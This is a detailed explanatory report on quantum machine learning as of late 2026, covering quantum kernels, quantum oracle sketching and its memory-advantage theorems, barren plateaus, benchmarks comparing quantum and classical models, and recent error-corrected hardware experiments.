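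For p = 11 and g = 2, the successive powers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. If the secret half is the first five, the labels in this order are +++++−−−−−. In numerical order, they are ++−++−−+−−. For a prime with 2,000 bits, the labels look random to anyone who cannot compute the logarithms.

The quantum learner uses a kernel, which is a measure of how similar two examples are. *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) describes quantum kernels as one of the two dominant approaches to machine learning on near-term quantum computers. The quantum computer calculates the similarities, and a classical algorithm such as a support vector machine uses them to draw a boundary between the classes. In Liu, Arunachalam and Temme's task, the quantum computer turns each example x into an equal superposition of x, xg, xg² and so on, up to a fixed number of terms. The kernel for two examples is the squared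 overlap of their superpositions.

In the small example, with a length of three, 1 becomes a superposition of 1, 2 and 4, and 2 becomes a superposition of 2, 4 and 8. They share two numbers out of three, so their similarity is 2/3 squared, or 4/9. The number 3 becomes a superposition of 3, 6 and 1, which shares no numbers with the superposition for 2. Examples are therefore similar when their logarithms are close, and the boundary is easy to find. Preparing the superpositions for a large prime requires Shor's algorithm.

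Training data don't help a classical learner, because anyone can produce examples with known logarithms by choosing the exponents first. A classical program that labelled new examples noticeably better than chance could be used to compute discrete logarithms quickly. An efficient classical learner therefore gets only about 50% of the labels right, while the quantum learner gets nearly all of them right.

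This is little evidence of a quantum advantage on ordinary data, because the labels follow exactly the rule that the kernel was built to detect, and nobody has found a reason for photographs or text to follow a similar rule. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (April 2026), Haimeng Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google Quantum AI and elsewhere call such tasks contrived because they hide a cryptographic or quantum problem inside a learning problem.

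### How quantum oracle sketching works

Zhao and colleagues looked for a quantum advantage on standard machine learning tasks, with classical data and no unproved assumptions. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, does not need QRAM. It uses random samples of the data, without storing them, to build an approximate oracle, which is a circuit that looks up data in superposition.

Suppose the data are a table with N entries, each 0 or 1, and the oracle has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every position whose entry is 1. A sign flip is a rotation by 180° in the complex plane. Each sample consists of a random position and its entry. If the entry is 1, the computer rotates the amplitude at that position by 180° × N/M, where M is the total number of samples. If the entry is 0, it leaves the amplitude unchanged. It discards each sample after this step. Each position comes up about M/N times,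 so the rotations at a position whose entry is 1 add up to about 180°.

With 1,000 entries and a million samples, each rotation is 0.18°. A typical position comes up 1,000 times, give or take 32, so the total rotation is within about 6° of the target. A bound quoted in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) implies that replacing the perfect oracle with this approximation changes the probability of any measurement result by at most about 1%.

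In quantum oracle sketching, the interference survives the many random rotations because each one changes the amplitude at only one position. Errors at different positions don't build up, so the overall error is only about N/M. For rotations in general, the error is about N²/M, and a single query would take around N² samples, which Zhao and colleagues say would eliminate any advantage.

An algorithm that makes Q queries needs fresh samples for each one, and each query must be Q times as accurate to keep the total error the same. The number of samples therefore grows as NQ², so ten queries take a hundred times as many samples as one. Zhao and colleagues proved that no other way of building queries from samples can improve on this quadratic growth, which they attribute to probabilities being squares of amplitudes.

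With more complicated rotations, the same approach can load vectors and sparse matrices, and the computer can then solve linear equations much as HHL does. To read out the answer, it prepares the final state repeatedly and makes a different random measurement each time. The results form a short record called a classical shadow, which an ordinary computer can use to make predictions for any number of new items, as long as each has few nonzero features. Earlier versions of the technique lost the signs of the quantities they estimated. The sign of a score decides which label an item gets, so Zhao and colleagues added an interference step to keep the signs.

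### The theorems and their proof

Zhao and colleagues proved a memory advantage for three tasks. In each, the quantum computer needs roughly as many samples as there are equations or items in the dataset.

| Task | Required output | Quantum memory | Classical memory that is too small | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with N unknowns | One quantity that depends on the solution, such as the heat lost in part of a power grid | A power of log N | N^0.99 | Sparse, well-conditioned matrix |
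| Classification with D features | The label of a new item | A power of log D | D^0.99 | Sparse data, well-conditioned after a standard adjustment; new item not too close to the boundary |
| Dimension reduction with D features | The new item's position along the direction in which the data vary most | A power of log D | D^0.99 | Sparse data; a rough first guess at the direction; one direction that clearly dominates |

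The exponent 0.99 could be replaced by any constant below 1. For a million features, D^0.99 is about 870,000, so, apart from constant factors, a classical machine needs nearly one unit of memory per feature. The classical machine gets the same number of samples as the quantum one but has unlimited time to compute between them.

The proof starts from a black-box problem and spreads its data over blocks of samples, so that no single block is informative. In one version, *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) splits each unknown bit into two random strings that reveal it only when combined. Every sample in a block contains the same type of string, so the two strings for a bit never arrive in the same block. A machine therefore has to store information from one block until the matching string arrives in another.

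A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block of N samples to the next, so over M samples it can carry at most about S × M/N bits in total. If the black-box problem takes C classical queries, this total must be at least about C. The quantum computer uses M = NQ² samples, so a classical machine with the same number of samples needs at least about C/Q² bits of memory.

A quadratic speedup in queries gives no memory advantage by this argument. For Grover's search, C is about N and Q is about √N, so C/Q² is about 1. Zhao and colleagues instead use a generalized version of Forrelation, the task of detecting a correlation between one list of signs and the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs a fixed number of queries, while a classical computer needs almost N. They then construct linear systems and datasets so that solving the system or learning from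 the data also solves this problem.

A classical algorithm that handles every allowed dataset must also handle these constructed ones, so the limit on memory applies to it. But the proof doesn't establish whether film reviews or gene measurements need so much memory. A classical method that uses less memory could work well on film reviews even if it fails on the constructed data.

### How much depends on the order of the data

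Several theorists have since examined how far the memory advantage depends on the way the data arrive. In *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) point out that the samples in Zhao and colleagues' model are neither independent nor in uniformly random order. This can matter because, on one network-cutting problem, quantum computers have an exponential memory advantage when an adversary chooses the order of the data but lose it when the order is random.

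Bouland and colleagues proved that an exponential quantum advantage is also possible when the data arrive in random order. Their main example is Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, where the entries of a completely random table arrive one at a time and a classical machine needs exponentially more memory than a quantum one. They also proved an advantage for some cases of polynomial fitting, but neither problem is a learning task.

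Chakrabarti and colleagues studied dense, well-conditioned linear systems, which dequantized algorithms can solve. They proved that at a fixed accuracy these algorithms can need about the fourth power of the number of queries a quantum computer makes, and that no classical algorithm with the same access to the data can do much better in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. Because the gap is larger than quadratic, it leads to a quantum memory advantage in Zhao and colleagues' model. With N unknowns and about N³ samples, a quantum computer needs about log N qubits, while a classical computer needs nearly N bits.

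For these systems, however, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that a classical computer also needs only about log N bits if it can reread the input, if both strings for a bit arrive together, or if it gets about N⁵ samples. These findings apply to their own linear systems and don't contradict Zhao and colleagues' theorems, but they show that the advantage can depend on data arriving in separated fragments that cannot be reread.

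Gülbahar describes a practical setting with a similar restriction. An aircraft drops many simple sensors over a disaster area, and each reports its readings and then erases them. A survey later reveals which sensors landed next to each other, and the receiver must estimate how often neighbours' readings differ. With N sensors, a quantum receiver needs memory proportional to log N, while a classical one needs at least about √N bits in the worst case. If the survey results are available before the readings arrive, a classical receiver can pick a few neighbouring pairs in advance and also needs only about log N bits. Gülbahar doesn't claim that the method would be useful on near-term hardware.

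### Simulated tests on film reviews and cells

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on four public datasets. The two main ones are film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, to be classified as positive or negative, and RNA measurements from about 68,000 human blood cells, to be sorted by cell type. They also tested dimension reduction on each dataset. The other two contain newsgroup posts and chemical compounds.

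All of these tests ran on classical computers, which cannot simulate circuits this deep on about 60 qubits. Zhao and colleagues relied instead on their proof that the quantum algorithm reaches the exact solution given enough samples. They calculated the exact solution classically, assumed the quantum algorithm would be equally accurate, and used a formula to calculate how many qubits it would need. For a table with 50,000 rows, 100,000 columns and at most 1,000 nonzero entries in any row or column, the formula gives 50 logical qubits. Doubling both the number of rows and the number of columns adds two qubits.

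Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three other kinds. Classical sparse-matrix algorithms and quantum algorithms with QRAM store every nonzero entry of the dataset. Streaming algorithms store about one number per feature, and can use less memory by merging features at random, but this reduces accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that their method needs fewer than 60 logical qubits on the two main datasets. Counting each qubit and each stored number as one unit of memory, they report using about six orders of magnitude less memory than the methods that store the data, and about four orders of magnitude less than the streaming algorithms.

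Zhao and colleagues also tried two streaming algorithms that identify the most informative features and track them separately. The better one raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at intermediate memory sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest. On three of the four datasets, every streaming algorithm needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum method, and on the fourth, more than 2,000. The newsletter article *quantum advantage on classical data* objects that all these classical methods are general-purpose, while the best results on machine learning benchmarks usually come from methods tuned to the dataset. Zhao and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

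The amounts of memory involved are small. At four bytes each, 10,000 numbers take up 40 kilobytes. Even 60 million numbers, a million times the number of logical qubits in a 60-qubit machine, take up only 240 megabytes, which fits easily in a phone, whereas 60 logical qubits could require tens of thousands of physical ones. The tests therefore support the predicted growth in memory, but the saving has no practical value at these sizes. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao says that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that observing this advantage would also take a universe-sized dataset and a correspondingly long time.

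The comparison also doesn't count samples, because Zhao and colleagues gave every method as many as it needed. The classical streaming algorithms came close to their final accuracy after tens of passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues mention that the quantum method, with a simple readout, could take on the order of 10⁸ passes if the score that decides the label is as small as 10⁻⁴. They consider such worst-case estimates unreliable, because a rough estimate of the score is often enough to get the label right. Finding the actual number of passes would require simulating the whole circuit, which they have not done.

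### What a memory saving would be worth to AI developers

AI developers already have enough storage for their training data. The 10¹³ tokens used to train a large language model take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each and fit on a few hard drives. None of the theorems limits a classical machine that can store the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine would take a number of steps comparable to a quantum computer's and might finish sooner, because classical gates are faster.

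The quantum computer also has to process its samples one at a time. At one microsecond per sample, 10¹³ samples take about 116 days. As with Grover's search, a microsecond is optimistic. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) notes that even one small rotation may take many gates, because selecting a single position can involve the whole register.

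One sample per entry is also far too few. In the earlier example, an oracle for 1,000 entries took a million samples. At the same accuracy, one query to a table with 10¹³ entries would take 10¹⁶ samples, or more than 300 years at a microsecond each. The time grows with the square of the number of queries. Zhao and colleagues hope to shorten the process by doing many rotations in parallel, which may work because most can be done in any order. That would need more hardware, and they have not yet worked out how much.

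Markidis adds that the quantum state must last for the whole stream, and that new data must be able to control a running computation. Current quantum computing services usually accept finished circuits and return results afterwards. Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples and compiles them into a circuit in advance. Relatively few samples were enough for a task of matching similar DNA sequences. However, the circuits were still too deep for current machines, and storing a compiled circuit gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

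The models in the theorems are also much simpler than neural networks. A linear classifier for film reviews, for example, gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so the effect of one word cannot depend on the others. *Expanding Quantum Oracle Sketching and Classical Shadows* (2026), a short manuscript from QDR Labs, proposes an extension to some non-linear models. Training a large neural network uses enormous amounts of memory, mostly to hold the network's parameters and intermediate results, which quantum oracle sketching does not compress. Zhao writes on Quantum Frontiers that the results do not yet imply any immediate usefulness for large language models.

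Zhao and colleagues make a stronger case for a quantum advantage when the data keep changing. If a dataset stays the same, a classical machine with little memory might compensate by reading more samples, so they proved a second set of theorems in which the data change after roughly every N samples while the rule to be learned stays approximately the same. For example, film reviewers' vocabulary might shift without changing which reviews are positive. A quantum computer still needs only about N samples. A classical machine with a memory of N^0.99 (or D^0.99 for the tasks with D features) needs superpolynomially more, because it cannot collect enough information before the data change. These theorems also don't cover a machine that can store all the data from one period.

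The best practical example may be a scientific instrument that produces more data than anyone can store. Zhao cites the Large Hadron Collider, which generates petabytes per hour and retains perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer would have to keep up with that rate, and one petabyte per hour is about 280 kilobytes every microsecond. A linear model would also have to be able to answer the physicists' question.

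### Learning from noisy quantum states

A quantum learner can also need less data if the data are quantum states. Earlier work proved that this advantage is exponential for one task, assuming no noise. In *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the advantage would survive on existing hardware. They used simulation and analysis, and did not run the task on a quantum computer.

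Each example in the task is a state of n qubits whose 2ⁿ amplitudes all have the same size. A hidden function f, different for each state, determines which amplitudes are negative. Each amplitude is labelled by n bits, and a hidden string of n bits, the same for all states, groups the amplitudes into pairs. The string specifies which bits of one amplitude's label to flip to get the label of its partner. For a new state, the learner has to name any one pair and say whether its two amplitudes have the same sign.

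A fully quantum learner first works out the hidden string from labelled examples. It then applies a short quantum circuit to the new state, which makes the two amplitudes in each pair add up or cancel. Without noise, one copy of the state is enough to give a correct answer. A learner that measures first, with a method chosen before the hidden string is known, and does the rest on a classical computer needs a number of copies that grows exponentially with n.

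Noise causes the quantum learner to make mistakes too, so Danaci and colleagues calculated how many copies the measure-first methods would need to match its reduced accuracy. They simulated noisy circuits of up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to larger ones. At 30 to 40 qubits, a measure-first method making one measurement per microsecond would need months or years to match the quantum learner, even with unlimited classical computing power.

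The result depends strongly on the type of noise. Suppose noise with a strength of 5% acts on each of 30 qubits and the hidden string involves all of them. Danaci and colleagues' formula implies that, before counting errors in its own circuit, the quantum learner would be right 73% of the time if the noise makes qubits lose energy, but only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, if it scrambles the phases of the amplitudes. The learner's own circuit also becomes less reliable as n grows, and the advantage disappears beyond a certain size.

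Danaci and colleagues call the task contrived and discuss how it might be generalized. The measure-first methods in their comparison measure one copy at a time. The advantage also depends on f being available only through quantum states. If f were an ordinary computer program, a classical computer that knew the hidden string could answer by running the program twice, once for each member of a pair.

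## Tests of quantum neural networks in simulation

Theorists designed the quantum learners in those proofs by hand, each for a task whose structure they already knew. A quantum neural network is closer to the methods behind modern AI because it is a general-purpose circuit with adjustable settings, and training on examples determines what it computes. No one has proved that such circuits beat classical models on ordinary data, so researchers test them, mostly by simulating a few qubits on a classical computer.

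### How a quantum neural network learns

The name is somewhat misleading, as Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, point out, because the circuit contains no neurons. A typical one classifies an example as follows:

1. It encodes the input, often by rotating each qubit by an angle proportional to one feature of the example.
2. It applies several layers of gates. Each layer contains rotations by adjustable angles, which are the network's parameters, and two-qubit gates that entangle the qubits.
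3. It measures one or more qubits, counting a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. The average over many shots is the output, and its sign gives the label.

During training, a classical computer compares the output with the correct label and changes the angles to reduce the error. To do this it needs the gradient, which describes how much the output changes when each angle changes slightly.

The smallest such network has one qubit, one input x and one parameter θ. Both x and θ rotate the qubit about the same axis, and the output is cos(x + θ). The parameter-shift rule finds the gradient by running the circuit with θ increased by 90°, running it again with θ reduced by 90°, and halving the first output minus the second. If x + θ is 60°, the outputs are −0.87 and 0.87, so the gradient is −0.87, the exact slope of the cosine at 60°. A very small shift would also work in principle, but the randomness of the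 measurements would hide the change in output.

Kerenidis (2026) explains in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that computing gradients requires two separate circuits for each parameter. A classical neural network avoids this by using backpropagation, which stores the intermediate results of a calculation and then works backwards through them once. This gives the gradients for all parameters with only as much computation as a few forward calculations. A quantum computer cannot store its intermediate states this way, because measuring them destroys the superposition and no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

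With a million parameters and 1,000 shots per circuit, one training example requires two billion circuit runs. At a microsecond per run, that takes 33 minutes. With as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, it would take about 43 years. Some methods randomly shift many parameters at once and need only a few circuits per update, but their gradient estimates are noisier.

### Barren plateaus

More qubits can also make each gradient harder to measure. A circuit with many layers and random settings spreads the amplitude over all 2ⁿ possible readings of its n qubits. The measured qubit is 0 in about half of these readings, which count as +1, and 1 in the rest, which count as −1, so they nearly cancel in the average. As with many coin tosses, the remaining imbalance is typically about 1/√(2ⁿ). The output is this close to zero at almost every setting of the parameters, so it hardly changes when one of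 them moves. Researchers call such a flat region a barren plateau.

The error of an average over M shots is about 1/√M, so detecting a gradient of 1/√(2ⁿ) takes about 2ⁿ shots. The table gives approximate figures for one parameter and one training example.

| Qubits | Typical gradient | Shots needed | Time at one microsecond per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million | 1 second |
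| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 0.000001 | 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 10¹⁵ | 36 years |

With far fewer shots, measurement noise determines the direction of each update, so the parameters change at random. Good settings may still exist, but the measurements give the training method no useful information about where they are.

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, describe the problem more generally. The circuit's output is the overlap between the input state and the measurement after the measurement has been traced back through the gates. For n qubits, both are vectors in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions, and two unrelated vectors in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they have almost no overlap. To avoid a plateau, the designer has to keep the calculation in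 a much smaller part of the space.

### Trainable circuits and classical simulation

Designers have found several ways to keep the gradient from shrinking as a circuit gets wider, but Cerezo and colleagues argue that most of them also make the circuit easy to simulate. Their clearest example is a shallow circuit with gates only between neighbouring qubits. Suppose it has 1,000 qubits and five layers, and only one qubit is measured at the end. No more than ten qubits can influence the result, so the gradient doesn't shrink as more qubits are added. But a classical computer can then ignore the other 990 qubits and calculate the output from the 1,024 amplitudes that describe the remaining ten.

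Other designs avoid plateaus by building a symmetry into the gates or starting with very small rotation angles. Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits that had been proved to avoid plateaus. In every case the proof identified a small space that contains the relevant part of the calculation, and they found a classical algorithm that works in that space in polynomial time. If the input is a complicated quantum state, a quantum device may have to measure some of the state's properties before training can run on a classical computer. These measurements are unnecessary for ordinary data encoded by rotating each qubit separately.

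This is a pattern across known designs, and Cerezo and colleagues do not claim that it holds for every possible design. For some families, the classical algorithm works for typical random settings but could fail at the settings that training reaches. Someone might also find a "warm start", a starting point with large gradients, where no small space to simulate is known. The argument doesn't cover quantum Boltzmann machines, which learn to imitate a distribution and use a different measure of error. Even a polynomial-time classical simulation can be slow enough for a quantum computer to finish first.

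Cerezo and colleagues constructed a circuit, which they call highly contrived, that avoids barren plateaus and is hard to simulate classically, assuming that a cryptographic problem is hard.

Kerenidis, who now works at the company Quantum Signals and co-wrote the quantum recommendation algorithm that Tang later nearly matched, proposed a less contrived design in October 2026. The circuit keeps the number of qubits that read 1 fixed at k. If there are n qubits in total, the variance of the gradient is proportional to k³/n⁵, so it shrinks only polynomially. The best known classical method for imitating the circuit's readings takes time exponential in k. Kerenidis estimates that this method would need about 10¹⁵ operations to produce one reading at k = 100.

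Kerenidis also reduces the number of circuits needed for each update, because one set of measurements can be used for many parameters. With 1,000 qubits and k = 100, the number falls from about four million to 400,000.

The argument of Cerezo and colleagues still partly applies to this design. The gradient result concerns the average of a quantity that involves two qubits, and Kerenidis notes that a classical computer can calculate such averages efficiently. Only sampling the full readings is hard for a classical computer. This fits a possibility that Cerezo and colleagues had raised, that a classical computer could train the circuit and a quantum computer could then generate samples from it. It is still unknown whether those samples would be useful for any real task.

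### The 2024 benchmark

Before 2024, most published tests made quantum models look better than classical ones. Bowles and colleagues at the quantum computing company Xanadu found 55 papers on quantum machine learning up to the end of 2023 with a form of the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

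They then ran their own comparison. They narrowed 3,500 papers down to 29 frequently cited proposals that a standard simulator could run. They drew 15 of these at random and could implement the designs from 11, which gave them 12 quantum models. Most were quantum neural networks or quantum kernels. Two were image classifiers based on convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern in every part of a picture.

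Bowles and colleagues tested these models on 160 small datasets from six kinds of task. Five kinds were artificial, including one in which a flat boundary separated the two classes and another in which the models had to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The sixth used shrunken images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The quantum circuits had at most 18 qubits. For comparison, Bowles and colleagues tested a simple neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network, all well short of the state of the art. They tuned the settings of both the quantum and the classical models.

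In each of the three families, the classical model had the best average rank. The quantum model that came closest was a hybrid, with a quantum circuit between two layers of a classical neural network. It came first on three of the seven benchmarks for its family and second to the classical network on the other four. In a small additional test, a classical layer put in place of the circuit changed the data in much the same way, so the circuit may have contributed little.

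Nearly all the quantum models did badly on the task that was supposed to be the easiest, in which a flat boundary separates the classes. Rotations repeat after a full turn, so a model that encodes its inputs as angles tends to produce wavy boundaries. On harder versions of the tasks, the quantum models' performance did not improve relative to that of the classical models.

Bowles and colleagues also removed the entangling gates from some of the circuits. Without entanglement, a circuit on n qubits splits into n separate one-qubit circuits, which a classical computer can simulate however large n is. The hybrid's accuracy did not fall. A quantum kernel without entanglement ranked above all the entangled kernels and below only the classical support vector machine. A quantum Boltzmann machine and a network that feeds the data into its circuit repeatedly did get worse. Bowles and colleagues could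 not tell whether these two models needed entanglement or had just lost useful gates, which a better design without entanglement might replace.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of other kinds of data mostly found the same. In *Quantum vs. classical*, Fellner, Kreplin and colleagues (2025) compared five quantum and three classical models on 27 tasks of predicting chaotic time series. They tuned all the models and simulated the quantum ones without noise. Two classical networks designed for sequences had the best average ranks. The best quantum models contained classical layers, and two quantum models designed for sequences came last. On one dataset only, a hybrid quantum-classical model matched the best classical network with up to ten times fewer parameters.

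*Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (Kakavand, Strohmeyer and Schlotter, 2026) compares quantum and classical kernels on nine tabular datasets. None of its 29 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The choice of dataset explained 73% of the variation in performance, and the choice of kernel only 9%. One trained quantum kernel did well on a breast cancer dataset but took about 2,000 times as much computation.

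*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares quantum models with classical ones restricted to about the same size. In seven matched pairs, the classical model was still more accurate or won more often. In one pair, the models had to learn a route between opposite corners of a six-dimensional cube. The classical model always succeeded, while the quantum one, which had about a quarter as many parameters, succeeded 88% of the time. The quantum model also took about 350 times as long to train, but that was because it was simulated, so the figure doesn't predict its speed on a quantum computer.

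A test can fail to find a significant difference simply because it is too small. Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026), in *Matched but Not Better*, therefore tested directly whether quantum and classical models were equivalent. They reduced each of six medical datasets to four features and gave every model the same features and the same 25 splits into training and test data. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random member of one class, such as patients with diabetes, above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.

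On average, the quantum kernel scored 0.006 below a similar classical kernel, and the quantum neural network scored 0.007 below the best classical model. Each pair counted as equivalent within a margin of 0.02. Removing entanglement again made no significant difference. Siraj and colleagues think the tuned quantum kernel did about as well as the classical one because it had become nearly the same kernel.

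### How an apparent advantage can arise

Selective reporting alone can make the worse type of model look better. Bowles and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary field in which classical models average 65% accuracy and quantum models average 55%, with somewhat more variation. Each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models and publishes only the best, alongside a single classical model. The published quantum models then average 74%, so readers would conclude that quantum models are better, even though nobody cheated.

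Tuning can have an even larger effect. A quantum kernel has a setting called the bandwidth, which scales the inputs before they become rotation angles. Siraj and colleagues found that leaving it at 1 reduced the quantum scores from 0.70–0.99 to 0.48–0.59, about the same as guessing. Poor tuning could therefore make a good quantum model look useless, or make it look superior if the classical model is the one poorly tuned.

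The data can also be much easier than they seem. Simulators can handle only a few tens of features, so researchers often shrink the MNIST images. At a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, about 70% of the test images also appear in the training set, according to an analysis that Bowles and colleagues cite. Many studies use only two of the ten digits, and a simple linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 almost perfectly, so a score of 99% on that task is little evidence of a quantum network's ability.

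Researchers can also choose among many measures of success. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, a quantum convolutional network had higher precision than its classical counterpart, meaning that a larger share of the images it labelled positive were positive. But it missed more of the positive images and had slightly lower accuracy. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026*, describes a study that promoted its quantum network as having 94% fewer parameters than the classical model, although simulating the network took about 1,200 times as long as the classical model at the largest input size. *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026), a survey, lists parameters, gates, training rounds and running time among the measures in use, and concludes that such differences make fair comparison difficult.

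### What small simulations leave open

Small simulations can test whether a particular design suits a particular kind of data and whether its quantum parts contribute anything. They cannot demonstrate a quantum speedup, because a classical computer does the whole calculation. Most also give quantum models an unrealistic advantage by calculating outputs exactly, while a real machine has to estimate them from shots. When Siraj and colleagues allowed 1,024 shots for each kernel entry and added moderate gate noise, the average score fell by 0.054, far more than the original gap between the quantum and classical kernels. Nearly all of the loss came from the limited number of shots.

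The size limit is hard to avoid because training repeats the circuit many times, which makes training a 30-qubit network in simulation much harder than simulating one run of a 30-qubit circuit. With 250 training examples, a quantum kernel requires simulating about 30,000 circuits before any tuning. Bowles and colleagues found that evaluating some models with fewer than ten qubits on a single dataset could take more than a day on a computing cluster.

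Some of the expected difficulties hardly appear at these sizes. Siraj and colleagues say that their four-qubit circuits are too small to have barren plateaus. They did see a related effect when they went from four to 12 qubits on two of the datasets. In an untuned quantum kernel, the variance of the similarities between examples fell by a factor of nearly 10,000, so almost all pairs looked equally similar. Tuning the bandwidth kept this from ruining the predictions, and at 12 qubits the quantum kernel still roughly matched the classical one. These results don't establish what would happen at 100 qubits.

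Larger quantum models could also do better than the results from small ones suggest. Classical neural networks behave very differently with large amounts of data, and Bowles and colleagues warn against using results on small datasets to predict results on large ones. Shrinking a dataset to a few features may remove patterns that a larger circuit could use. The benchmarks are good evidence against claims that today's small quantum networks beat classical ones, but much weaker evidence about networks too large to simulate.

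Kerenidis argues that researchers should build quantum networks they can train at a large size and find out by experiment what the networks are good for, as happened with deep learning. Experiments on real tasks showed the value of convolutional networks and transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) before anyone had a theory that predicted their success.

The comparison is a reason to run those experiments, but it doesn't make success likely. Developers of classical networks had backpropagation and could try larger models whenever faster chips became available. Quantum networks have no comparably efficient way to calculate gradients, and generic ones become harder to train as they grow. Kerenidis accepts that theory cannot show whether functions that are hard for classical computers are also useful, and that this has to be tested with large networks on real hardware.

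## Experiments on quantum hardware, including a language model

Experiments on real quantum hardware are still small. Helios, the computer on which the company Quantinuum set a record for error-corrected memory in October 2026, has 98 physical qubits, far fewer than the 1,000 qubits in Kerenidis's example of a trainable quantum network. Some experiments have greatly reduced the number of measurements needed to learn about a quantum system. In one experiment, adding quantum circuits to a language model made the model's predictions slightly better but its calculations much slower.

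### What the machines can do in late 2026

In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested Helios as a memory by storing one logical qubit in 73 of its barium ions. In each run, they did 20 rounds of error checks and then read the qubit out. The result was wrong in three of 29,000 runs, or about five times per million rounds. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from three to nine per million. Google's Willow chip had 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

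The error rate on Helios fell as the code grew, from about 550 errors per million rounds with 13 ions to 38 with 37 ions and five with 73. Part of the improvement came from a new way to handle ions that slip out of the two energy levels used as 0 and 1. Each ion has six other levels close by, and an ion in one of them spreads errors to the ions it interacts with. Lasers now return most of these ions to the original two levels during pauses that the machine needs anyway.

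Another Helios experiment, described in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), stored two logical qubits in 20 data qubits, with an error rate of about 46 per million rounds for each. The 37-ion code that Lavasani and colleagues tested is about as reliable but uses 19 data qubits for a single logical one. (The remaining ions carry out the checks.)

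Storing one qubit well is much easier than running a long computation. At five errors per million rounds, a hundred logical qubits would have an error about once every 2,000 rounds even if they only stored information. A computation also needs gates between logical qubits. Lavasani and colleagues applied up to 209 random two-qubit operations in a row to a pair of logical qubits and found about one error per 14,000 operations, compared with one per 1,050 on unprotected ions. They used the 37-ion code because Helios has too few ions for two logical qubits of the largest size.

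These operations used only Clifford gates, such as the Hadamard gate. Clifford gates are easy to apply to logical qubits in this code, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. A quantum speedup therefore needs another kind of gate, usually the T gate, which rotates the amplitude of 1 by 45°. To apply a T gate to a logical qubit, the machine typically prepares a "magic state" on other qubits, combines it with the logical qubit and makes a measurement. The result determines the next gate, so a classical computer has to interpret the error checks before the calculation can continue. Lavasani and colleagues interpreted their error checks after the runs had finished, and they have not yet demonstrated high-quality magic states in this code.

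On 2 December, Quantinuum (2026) announced progress on the timing problem. During a computation on Helios, graphics processors decoded the error checks quickly enough to determine the machine's next step seven times. In a separate test, this decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At the lower rate, about half of runs would still contain an error after 100 layers.

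IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", according to a joint statement by IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chip company AMD, reported in OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The statement doesn't define a hard operation, though T gates are the obvious candidates. It says a US Department of Energy competition aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028, about 230 times as many operations as IBM has run. The department's own page sets a minimum of 100 logical qubits, and Congress has yet to approve most of the $215 million in funding.

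To run 100,000 operations without an error even a third of the time, a machine must average no more than about one error per 100,000 operations. The memory on Helios already has a lower error rate than that per round, but no published T gate described so far comes close.

### Linear equations and optimization on logical qubits

In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) ran small versions of QAOA and HHL, the algorithms for optimization and linear equations, on logical qubits in Helios and an older Quantinuum machine. The team came from Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase, and *Physical Review X* published the work on 19 November, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). They encoded each logical qubit in seven physical ones, using a small code that can correct one error at a time. Their T gate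 failed about 2.7 times per thousand uses, roughly a fifth of the rate in an earlier experiment.

One of the QAOA problems was to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible, which is useful in communications engineering. For sequences of five and six numbers, Perlin and colleagues found that a two-layer circuit gave the best answer more often when they used more T gates to approximate its rotations more accurately. This happened even though extra gates can fail on a noisy machine and make the answers worse. The five-number circuit grew from 399 to 551 physical two-qubit gates.

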